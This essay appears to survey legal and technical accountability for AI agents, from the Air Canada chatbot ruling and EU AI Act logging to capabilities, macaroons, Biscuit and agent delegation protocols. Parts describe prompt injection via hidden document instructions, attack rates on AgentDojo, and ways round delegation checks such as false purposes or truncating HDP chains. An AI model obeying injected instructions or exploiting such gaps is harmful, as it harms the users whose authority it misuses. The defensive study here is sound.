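In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The website's chatbot said that a traveller who had already flown could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and, a few days later, one back. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that stated the policy correctly.

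Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

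The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which meant that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two fares in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total the tribunal used, so Moffatt may have been slightly underpaid.)

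Records mattered more than legal theory. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and applied for the refund within a week of buying the first ticket. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not supply the contract terms the airline relied on. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way.

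This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and its facts were simple, with one company running one chatbot on its own website. If the chatbot had got the wrong answer from another firm's agent, Moffatt's claim against Air Canada would probably have been much the same, since the answer would still have appeared on Air Canada's site. The dispute between the two companies would have been harder, and a customer's screenshot could not have settled it.

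### Who should answer for an AI agent

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposal by some scholars to amend agency law so that a program can legally be an agent, and to identify the principal by who was involved, who supervised the program and who could directly control it. The legal rules on subagents might then apply to AI sub-agents with few changes. The survey criticizes this whole debate for relying on the common law and leaving out civil-law countries and other legal traditions.

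Kolt takes a further objection to a test based on control from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. If people are liable for an agent only to the extent that they control it, a company can reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Making the program itself pay is also difficult. Oliver argues that a program designed to protect its own funds would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

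*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) reports that Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, would treat AI agents as risky agents without addressing the programs' legal status. Courts would judge the people behind an agent by objective standards of conduct, without having to decide what the program intended. Using an AI agent instead of a human one would not reduce the care a person owes. However, negligence law normally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. A user who cannot know which sub-agents will take part in a job is even less able to foresee what they will do.

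Kolt proposes dividing liability among developers, deployers and users according to how well each could have prevented the harm and what resources each has to repair it. A company that saw the safety tests and could change the agent's design would bear more of the liability than a customer who gave it a one-sentence instruction. Kolt also draws on the Restatement's rule that a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under that rule, an orchestrator's operator could be liable for negligently choosing a poor sub-agent.

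*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects that Kolt gives no concrete technical way to put these ideals into practice. Kolt's two criteria can also point to different companies. A small start-up may have written the faulty instruction, while the developer of the underlying model has the money. Courts would need a way to weigh the two criteria, and a rule that gave more weight to resources would give careful large companies a reason to avoid careless small ones or charge them more.

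Agency law could instead serve as a guide for engineers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* treats it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and opposes applying it directly. *AI Agents and the Law* proposes building agency law's lessons into alignment training, in which developers train a model to behave as they intend, and expressly does not argue for legal personhood. An agent trained this way might check with its user before engaging another company. But a well-trained agent will still sometimes buy the wrong ticket, and neither a list of goals and harms nor a training method determines who pays for it.

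Sub-agents remain a gap in this area. Kolt asks when an AI agent should be able to appoint one, whether it may hire a human, and whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that engaged it or also to the human principal. Kolt thinks the Restatement's rule of consent or emergency might be adaptable but is unlikely to settle everything. Consent looks more useful than emergency, because an agent that can message its user in a second will seldom be able to claim that communication was not feasible, except perhaps when the user is asleep.

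### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses the need for evidence by requiring records, but only for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and some police work. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that filters job applications would generally be high-risk, but one that books holidays is not high-risk merely because it can spend money.

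Three articles deal with logs:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events over its lifetime. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, for which the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.
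- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows.
- **Article 26** covers deployers, who use a system in their professional work. They too must keep logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance notes.

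None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but moves the date they start to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, they apply from 2 August 2028.

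A type of system already on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For Annex I systems, the Commission can also limit particular duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The regulation mentions "Agentic AI" under other emerging technologies in a list of codes for the bodies that certify systems.

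Article 12 does not mention delegation. A recruitment system could log every input, output and error without recording which agent instructed which, or what permission came with the instruction. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs fall short of what the article requires when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercised. That reading is demanding, and because the article requires logging events "relevant" to three broad purposes, a provider could reasonably defend a narrower one.

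The six-month minimum may also be too short for a dispute. Fifteen months passed between Moffatt's first conversation with the chatbot and the tribunal's decision. If a job applicant first suspects unfair treatment a year after being rejected, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log.

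## The compiler that overwrote a billing file: early answers from computer security

The law treats a program as the tool of whoever runs it, but an operating system has to decide what each program may do to each file. Security engineers therefore had to deal with delegation between programs decades before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named one of the problems they found. Hardy's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. He calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

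### Two sources of authority

Around 1977, Tymshare customers paid for time on the company's computers. They could run a compiler from a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler write statistics to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

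SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL. A customer learned its name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's licence and, with every access check working as designed, opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

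Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files in SYSX, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code for the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the licence.

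The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. Customers lent it their authority by running it, and Tymshare gave it the licence. The programmers meant it to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. But a request to open a file could not specify which authority to use, and the operating system accepted either. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from several sources, and calls it confused if someone has manipulated it into using one of them inappropriately.

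Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities for each request. Under the customer's authority, a request to open BILL failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system also had kinds of authority unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file had become so complicated that Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

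### Handing over the file instead of its name

Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler another for the output file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file, so knowing its name would be useless.

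The usual alternative is an access control list, which is attached to a resource and lists who may use it. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access control list is a column and a user's set of capabilities is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that the two differ in how programs make requests. With access lists, a program names a file, and the request succeeds if the program has any suitable authority. They call this ambient authority and compare it to a door that has no key and opens for the right people. With capabilities, a program must present the particular authority it wants to use. In the flight example, the booking agency's agent would have to present the credential that the user had supplied for this ticket, rather than just asking a payment service to "charge the customer's card".

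Capabilities also work well in chains. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a file. She creates a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the file, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder only. If Bob passes that capability to Ted, Ted can use the forwarder too. When Alice switches the forwarder off, both lose access to the file, even if Alice has never heard of Ted. This method dates from 1974. Later tokens such as macaroons also let a holder narrow the authority before passing it on.

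Hardy had a stake in the argument as senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities. He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but gives no measurements. The compiler example does not depend on that claim. With capabilities, a programming error could still send the statistics to the wrong file, but a customer could no longer destroy the billing records just by typing a file name.

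### Working out who is behind a request

A server that receives a request from another machine has a further problem, because the request may have passed through several programs on its way from the user. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for working out who is behind such a request and whether to grant it. The parties in the logic can be people, machines, groups or communication channels. It needs four main expressions:

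- **A says s** means that party A makes the statement s, which can be a request such as "read file foo".
- **A speaks for B**, written A ⇒ B, means that if A says something, the server can proceed as if B had said it.
- **B quoting A** says s if B says that A says s. B could be mistaken or lying.
- **B for A** is B acting on A's behalf, after A has delegated to B and B has accepted.

Any party can let another speak for it. If A says that B speaks for A, written B ⇒ A, the server accepts this. A can also let B speak only for a weaker version of A, such as "A as Accounting", which is A limited to the role of running an accounting program.

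Lampson and colleagues' main example has two handovers. A user *U* logs in to a workstation *W*, and the workstation runs an accounting program that needs to read the file foo on a server. *C* is the channel that carries the program's messages. Leaving out the encryption keys and the operating system, the server can derive its decision like this:

1. At login, *U* says that (*W* quoting *U*) ⇒ (*W* for *U*). *W* accepts by making the same statement while quoting *U*. From now on, whatever *W* says while quoting *U* counts as a statement by "*W* for *U*".
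2. *W*, quoting *U*, says that *C* ⇒ ((*W* as Accounting) for *U*). This is a weaker version of "*W* for *U*", so *W* is entitled to hand it over.
3. *C* says "read foo". By step 2, ((*W* as Accounting) for *U*) says "read foo".
4. A certificate shows that *W* belongs to a group *G* of approved machines, so *W* ⇒ *G*. It follows that ((*G* as Accounting) for *U*) says "read foo".
5. The access list for foo includes ((*G* as Accounting) for *U*) as a reader, and the server grants the request.

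If the same user ran a game on the same workstation and the game requested foo, step 3 would give ((*W* as Game) for *U*). That party is not on the list, so the server would refuse the request.

Both sides must consent in step 1 because "*W* for *U*" combines their authority. Lampson and colleagues want to keep a receiver from accidentally adding its own authority to someone else's request, which is roughly what the compiler did at Tymshare. Under their logic, the compiler would have asked to open BILL as "compiler for customer", and an access list that named only the compiler would not have matched. This extends Hardy's hats to any number of parties. But the programmer must still make the compiler quote the customer at the right moments, whereas a capability ties the access right to the file from the start.

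The server can save the whole derivation in its audit trail. An investigator would then have each statement, the channel it came through and the rule that justified each step, instead of the usual "access granted". However, "*U* says read foo" means only that the server may proceed as though *U* had made the request, even if *U* never typed or saw it. If someone took over the workstation, the audit trail would contain valid proofs for requests the user knew nothing about.

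To limit such damage, delegations in the system typically expired after about 30 minutes. Renewing one meant going back up the chain of senders, so if an earlier party refused to renew, the later ones lost their authority. Fifty researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation's research centre used the logic every day as their default authentication system.

### Horton: recording who used a capability

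A capability works for whoever holds it. If Alice lends Bob hers and he misuses it, the owner of the resource may be unable to tell his requests from Alice's. Systems with access lists do better here because they attach a user's identity to every action. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) acknowledges that nobody had yet refuted this criticism of capabilities. It cites *Traditional Capability-Based Systems* (Gligor, Huskamp and colleagues, 1987), which analyzes whether such systems could meet the US government's criteria for trusted computers.

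Their reply is Horton, a protocol that places intermediaries between programs, with proxies for outgoing messages and stubs for incoming ones. Each intermediary belongs to one party and carries the identity of another, so its owner knows whom to hold responsible for the messages or service coming from the other end. These identities work much like public keys, so they need not reveal anyone's real name.

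Suppose Alice's program can already reach Bob's program and a wiki page run by Carol. Alice wants her program to send Bob's a request that includes access to the page. None of the three trusts the others.

1. Alice's program sends the request to her proxy for Bob.
2. The proxy contacts the stub that Carol keeps for Alice and asks for a new one for Bob.
3. Carol's side creates the new stub, labels it with Bob's identity and returns it to Alice's proxy in a sealed package that only Bob can open.
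4. Alice's proxy logs that Bob is responsible for serving the request. It then sends the request, the package and Carol's identity to the stub that Bob keeps for Alice.
5. Bob's stub opens the package and uses the contents to create a proxy labelled with Carol's identity.
6. Bob's stub logs that Alice is responsible for the request and delivers it to his program, together with the new proxy.

From then on, Carol can attribute Bob's edits to him, and he can attribute any faults in the page to her. If Bob vandalises the page, Carol can switch off his stub and leave Alice's working.

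The sealed package has to prevent two frauds. If Alice could open it, she could send messages through Bob's stub, and Carol would blame Bob for them. If Alice could forge it, she could give Bob a fake page, and he would blame Carol when it failed. Sealing the stub so that only Bob can open it stops the first fraud but not the second, because anyone can seal something for Bob. The package therefore contains only a way to contact its maker. Bob uses this to send back a second sealed package that only Carol can open, and she uses its contents to deliver the real stub.

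Alice could instead lend Bob her own access to the page, but Carol would then blame her for whatever Bob did, so Alice has a reason to use the protocol. An Army commander who delegates a task still has to answer for it, whereas Horton lets Carol shift the blame for Bob's later actions from Alice to Bob, provided she knows that Bob is independent of Alice. Otherwise "Bob" could be a false name that Alice invented to take the blame. A sub-agent that an orchestrator starts itself is much like an invented Bob, and Carol would have good reason to keep blaming the orchestrator's operator.

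Horton's logs are also meant for the parties themselves. Miller, Donnelley and Karp deliberately avoid non-repudiation and accept that Bob can enter false data in his own log. Carol's log gives her enough reason to cut Bob off, but it would not prove to an outsider that he did anything. The protocol assumes that Alice already has secure connections to Bob and Carol, and it involves Carol's side in every handover. Miller, Donnelley and Karp wrote working versions in two programming languages and argued for the protocol's security by going through possible attacks, but they reported no trials with users.

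### Six ways to delegate to an AI agent

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, apply some of these ideas to AI agents. The two Huawei researchers object that OAuth, a common standard for giving applications limited access to accounts, puts permissions into tokens whose contents cannot change as a job develops. They store delegations as links in a graph of users, agents and resources instead, and consult the graph at each request. They distinguish six types of delegation:

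| Type | What the agent may do | How the model handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Act for the user without constraints | A plain link from user to agent |
| Scoped | Use only some of the user's permissions or resources | Links from agents and resources to a scope |
| Conditional | Act only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network | A condition on the link |
| Temporal | Act only during a set period | A time condition on the link |
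| Depth-bounded | Pass the authority on at most *K* times | Outlined for small, fixed *K* |
| Group | Act only if enough people approve, such as three out of five | A separate check before the link enters the graph |

In the flight example, if *K* = 1, the user's agent could pass authority to the booking agency's agent, but that agent could not pass it on to the airline's agent.

Ibrahim and Li describe full delegation as an unconditional "speaks for" and equate it with impersonation. In the 1992 logic, this corresponds to *U* saying that *W* ⇒ *U*. "*W* for *U*" is more cautious because it keeps both names in the request. Full delegation also fits poorly with Ibrahim and Li's own requirement that agents should not impersonate users, although their graph lists each agent separately.

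An agent gets access to a resource only if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a human who has access, and the agent has an active session in the resource's scope, such as a particular project. For example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which lets one sub-agent read design documents and another change code. If a document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code, the reading agent may try to follow it but has no authority to publish the code. The coding agent does have authority to change the code, so if the reading agent's report misled the planner into passing the instruction on, the delegation check might not stop it.

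To measure the speed and memory use of these checks, Ibrahim and Li generated artificial permission data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users and about 786,000 links. They compared ordinary checks with checks that included agents. In the largest Drive case, the median time rose from about 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds, while the mean more than doubled because some checks were much slower. The generated chains had at most three delegations, and the tests did not run any AI agents.

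Ibrahim and Li also prove that adding agents leaves the human users' existing permissions unchanged. Their main theorem concerns the agents. If an agent *a* has permission *r* on an object *o*, then there is a human *u* such that

- *u* has permission *r* on *o*,
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*, and
- *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

An agent therefore loses access when no human still meets all three conditions, for example because the only delegation expired or someone removed it. The theorem does not guarantee attenuation, because it does not require the agents in the middle of the chain to have an active session in the scope. A sub-agent could therefore have access that the agent above it lacks. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of attenuation for later work.

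The theorem also guarantees only that a chain starts with *some* human who has permission, and that human may not be the person the agent is currently working for. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to the same assistant, and only Alice may read the salary file. Bob asks the assistant for a summary of it. The assistant has a valid chain from Alice and an active session in the right scope, so the check succeeds. Ibrahim and Li describe a session as belonging to one particular delegation, but the formal conditions do not link the session to *u*. Like Tymshare's compiler, the assistant has authority from two people, and its request does not record whose authority it is using. Under the 1992 logic, the request would come from "assistant for Bob" and would be denied if the salary file listed only "assistant for Alice".

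## Tokens that can be narrowed but not widened

An attenuating token carries its own limits, so a service does not have to look them up in a graph like Ibrahim and Li's. Anyone who holds the token can add a limit before passing it on, but the recipient cannot remove one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) described a simple way to build such a token, as an improvement on the cookies that websites use to recognise a logged-in browser.

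### The chain of signatures

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (Birgisson and colleagues call them caveats) and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. Without the key, nobody can predict the result, and nobody can work back from the result to the key. The service that issues the macaroon keeps a root key *K* and computes the first signature:

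*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

To add a restriction, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

The macaroon contains all the restrictions but only the latest signature. Anyone who has *s*₁ can add a new restriction *c*₂ and compute *s*₂ without contacting the service, but someone who has only *s*₂ cannot recover *s*₁, and so cannot remove *c*₂ and still have a valid macaroon. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the whole chain from *K* and compares the last value with the macaroon's signature. It then tests every restriction against the request and refuses the request if any fails.

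In the flight example, suppose the booking agency runs a reservation service that gives the user's agent a macaroon with three restrictions:

- *c*₁: the operation is "search" or "book"
- *c*₂: the price is at most 300 euros
- *c*₃: the date is today

The user's agent wants a sub-agent to compare fares but not buy anything, so it adds *c*₄, "the operation is search", computes *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, *c*₄) and sends the sub-agent the new macaroon.

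| Request | From the user's agent | From the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search today for fares up to 300 euros | Allowed | Allowed |
| Book a 280-euro seat today | Allowed | Refused under *c*₄ |
| Book the 2,400-euro seat today | Refused under *c*₂ | Refused under *c*₂ and *c*₄ |
| Search tomorrow for fares up to 300 euros | Refused under *c*₃ | Refused under *c*₃ |
| Book a 280-euro seat today, with *c*₄ deleted | Does not arise | Refused because the signature is wrong |

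To delete *c*₄ successfully, the sub-agent would have to present *s*₃, which it never received. Adding a fifth restriction that mentions booking would not help either, because the service requires all five to hold.

The price limit applies to each request separately, so the user's agent could still book three seats at 280 euros each unless the service keeps count. The user's agent must also keep its own macaroon away from the sub-agent. If it pastes everything it knows into the sub-agent's instructions, including *s*₃, the sub-agent can book too.

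### Requiring someone else's approval

A restriction can also require proof from a third party, which Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. For example, the user's agent could require that the user's bank confirm each purchase with the user before the reservation service accepts it.

1. The agent picks a fresh key and encrypts it for the bank, together with the condition "the user has approved". It encrypts a second copy of the key under the macaroon's current signature, which the reservation service can recompute.
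2. It adds both encrypted items to the macaroon as a restriction and updates the signature.
3. Whoever wants to book sends the bank its item. The bank decrypts it, asks the user and, if the user agrees, uses the key to create a second macaroon. The bank can add restrictions of its own, such as a lifetime of one minute.
4. The reservation service receives both macaroons, recovers the key from its own copy and checks the bank's macaroon with it.

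The reservation service doesn't need a relationship with the bank. The software that makes the request must bind the bank's macaroon to the original one before sending it. Otherwise, a fraudulent website that received both could reuse the bank's approval elsewhere.

Speed was one reason to build the design from HMAC. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and one RSA signature (a common kind of digital signature) took 458. López-Alt (2013) formally analysed the design in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. According to Birgisson and colleagues, her proofs showed that the encryption in step 1 must also detect tampering.

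Because macaroons use HMAC, however, checking one requires its root key. Anyone who has that key can also forge macaroons, so the service cannot safely give it to an airline or an auditor. The macaroon also does not record who added which restriction. If *c*₄ turns out to be wrong, the reservation service cannot determine whether the user's agent or some later holder added it.

### Checking without the secret

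Biscuit, a token format from the hosting company Clever Cloud, solves the first of these problems with public-key signatures. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, now hosts the project. The format's specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, builds a token from blocks:

1. The issuer signs the first block with its private root key. The block contains the rights and a new public key, and the token carries the matching private key.
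2. To add a restriction, the holder generates another key pair. It signs the restriction and the new public key with the private key from the token, then puts the new private key in its place.
3. A checker verifies the first block with the issuer's public root key, finds the next public key there, uses it to verify the second block, and continues to the end.

The recipient has only the newest private key. To pass off a shorter version of the token as complete, it would need an earlier key, which the previous holder has removed. An airline, an auditor or the user's lawyer can check the token with the issuer's public key but can't use that key to forge one.

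Biscuit also has a standard language for restrictions, a form of the logic language Datalog, which uses facts and rules. Clever Cloud complains in *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) that a macaroon's restriction is just a string of bytes, so each developer has to invent a way to write and test it. In an example from *Crate biscuit_auth*, the documentation for one of Biscuit's software libraries, a 249-byte token permits several operations on three files. Adding a block that restricts the token to reading one of those files increases its size to 385 bytes.

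Suppose the first block lets the holder read file 1, and the holder tries to gain access to file 2 by adding a block that grants it. By default, the service looks for rights only in the first block and its own rules, so it ignores the added grant and refuses a request to read file 2.

The keys in steps 1 and 2 are random and each is used for only one block, so they do not identify anyone. A named party can also sign a block with its permanent key, but this is optional. An ordinary Biscuit therefore proves that somebody narrowed the grant but not who did, so a design for tracing delegation has to require this additional signature.

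### Handovers that name both agents

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) adds those names. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and with A2A, a standard for communication between agents. Prakash points out that the Google DeepMind proposal *Intelligent AI Delegation* also builds on macaroons but has no implementation. AIP has implementations in Python and Rust.

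Its "invocation-bound capability tokens" come in a compact form for a single step and a chained form, based on Biscuit, for several steps. In one of Prakash's examples, a user's system signs a first block that permits searching and email, with a budget of 500 cents, at most three handovers and a lifetime of 30 minutes. The orchestrator adds a second block, signed with its own key. This block names the orchestrator and a research agent, permits only searching, reduces the budget to 100 cents and gives the purpose as "research query: climate policy trends". The research agent uses the token to call a search tool and can then add a completion block that records the cost, 3 cents, and a hash of the result.

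An investigator can read the narrowing, the names and the stated purposes from one token. The evidence is weaker for short-lived sub-agents because the orchestrator generates their keys. If it keeps a copy of a sub-agent's key, it can sign as that sub-agent, and an investigator can't tell from the signature which of them signed. The completion block is also only the agent's own report unless the delegator or an outside party countersigns it.

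The protocol is fast. Prakash's abstract gives a verification time of 0.049 milliseconds, but that is for the compact form in Rust, which has no chain to check. Chained tokens took 0.188 milliseconds to verify with no handovers and 0.745 with five. In ten runs with two agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to jobs that took about 2.7 seconds. Everything ran on a single computer, so the tests did not include delays between companies' networks.

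Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attacks in a security test. These were six scripted attacks, each repeated 100 times:

- using a tool outside the delegated scope
- delegating more often than the token allowed
- presenting an expired token
- checking a token against the wrong key
- leaving the purpose of a delegation empty
- altering a character in the token

The JSON Web Token, a widely used signed token, stopped four of the six. It missed the other two because ordinary tokens have no rules that limit delegation or require a purpose. The test shows that the software enforces its rules consistently, but repeating the attempts adds little, since the same check on the same kind of input should give the same result. An attacker could also get past the purpose rule by stating a false purpose.

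The budget only caps each token separately, and the checker does not add up what the agents have spent. An orchestrator with 500 cents could give ten sub-agents 500 cents each, and every token would pass. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. The first version also has no working way to revoke tokens, so it relies on them expiring within an hour.

*InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, objects that AIP's narrowing depends on evaluating rules at each handover. A signature proves who wrote a block, but the checker must still run a Datalog engine to decide whether the block is acceptable. Prakash likewise assumes an honest checker that performs every step.

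### One action per token

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) has a policy engine, rather than the agents, decide what to permit. The engine is ordinary software that follows rules a developer wrote. Each time an agent tries to use a tool, it sends the engine the request and a declared purpose. If the rules allow the action, the engine issues a signed token for it, and a gateway checks the token before the request reaches the tool. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance.

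An agent can pass its token to another agent in the same session if the new token satisfies five conditions:

- the action is the same
- the resource is the same
- the number of permitted calls is no higher
- the expiry time is no later
- the number of further handovers permitted is lower

The last condition means that every chain must end. The agent that delegates signs the handover. When the last agent makes a request, the gateway works back from that agent's token to the first one. At each handover, it checks the signature, the limits and any revocation. It finishes by checking the policy engine's signature on the first token.

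Because the action must stay the same, nobody can turn a "search or book" token into a "search" token. This restriction matters less because each token covers only one action. The user's agent would have separate tokens for searching and booking and would pass on the search token.

AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session, but the test was small and Suresh and Gao designed the scenarios themselves. Their larger tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks in areas such as banking and travel, AgentCap cut the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 45.63 to 5.09 per cent, and against GPT-5.4 from 33.23 per cent to zero. Without an attack, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and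 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

Checking a three-level chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds. Writing the policies is the bigger burden, and some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o exploited gaps in those policies. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents for future work. A company could use AgentCap for its own orchestrator and sub-agents, but the three agents in the flight example belong to different parties.

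### Recording a scope without enforcing it

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol records authorization and leaves enforcement to other software. In *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), the record starts with a signed statement of what a person authorized. The statement includes the person's identity, an expiry time, a session number and a scope. The scope has a free-text description of the intent and fields for things like permitted tools and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent then adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of what it is about to do. The signature on each entry covers the original authorization and all earlier entries.

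A checker goes through seven steps:

1. Check the protocol version.
2. Check that the token has not expired.
3. Verify the signature on the original authorization.
4. Look for gaps or duplicates in the numbering of the entries.
5. Verify the signature on each entry.
6. Compare the number of entries with the permitted maximum.
7. Check that the token belongs to the current session.

It can do this offline with the issuer's public key, the session number and the time. None of the steps compares an agent's action with the scope. If the user authorized "one economy ticket for at most 300 euros" and the last agent recorded "buying business class for 2,400 euros", the token would still pass. But an investigator would at least have both statements in one document.

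The first version has a serious gap, which Dalugoda acknowledges. All signatures use the issuer's key, so they do not prove which agent produced an entry. An agent can extend the chain on its own only if it has the issuer's private key, which would also let it forge the whole record. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

An agent could also delete the most recent entry and present a shorter chain that passes all seven steps, and separate keys would not fix this. No later signature covers the last entry, and the entries before it remain valid, so Dalugoda's claim that removing an entry makes verification fail is not true of the last one. Macaroons and Biscuit prevent such deletions by leaving out the earlier secret that a shorter chain would need.

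Dalugoda gives a checking time of under 2 milliseconds and a size of 4 to 8 kilobytes for a chain of ten agents, but reports no experiment.

### When is one task narrower than another?

A checker needs an ordering to determine whether a sub-agent's scope is narrower. Scope B is at most as wide as scope A if A permits everything B permits. Ibrahim and Li point out that every system of attenuation needs such an ordering and that the ordering depends on the field. Amounts are easy to order, since a limit of 200 euros lies within a limit of 300. For file paths, permission for one folder includes the folders inside it. A set of tools is narrower if it leaves some out and adds none.

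Sometimes neither of two scopes is narrower than the other. "Book for up to 300 euros" and "search at any price" each permit something the other does not. Even spending limits are hard to compare when one is in euros and the other in dollars, because which is narrower depends on the exchange rate.

Each restriction added to a macaroon is another condition that a request must satisfy, so adding one can never allow a request that would otherwise be refused. The service therefore does not need to compare scopes, for example to decide whether "window seat" is narrower than "economy". It must, however, be able to test each condition against a request. A restriction such as "only if the user would consider this a good deal" is easy to add, but no reservation service can test it.

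Tasks described in ordinary language are harder to check because a step in a task is often not a narrower version of it. Booking a flight may require looking up the user's passport number. This step is legitimate, but its scope includes personal documents that the user never mentioned when asking for a flight. A checker that accepts only narrower wording would block it, while one that accepts any useful step would have to judge which steps are useful.

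*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating the task itself as the authorization. The agent may do only what faithful execution requires, and its authority ends with the task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". No fixed scope can express this, because the permitted amount depends on the balance. Task-based authorization suits this case, since the instruction determines the amount once the balance is known. But "Book a cheap flight" can be faithfully carried out in many ways, and someone still has to decide what price counts as cheap.

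*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes another approach, which selects existing permissions by their similarity in meaning to the task. In the system Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task. Suresh and Gao compared Progent with AgentCap on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded at the same rate against both, but without attacks Progent completed 68.04 per cent of the tasks and AgentCap 78.35 per cent. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate requests because the model had not anticipated the details. The comparison favours AgentCap somewhat, since Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions.

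*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) tries to check whether each sub-task preserves the original intent. It first looks for suspicious keywords. It then uses a small language model to check whether the sub-task contradicts the user's request, and rejects the sub-task if it does. The system overrides this rejection if the sub-task contains familiar office terms and no suspicious ones.

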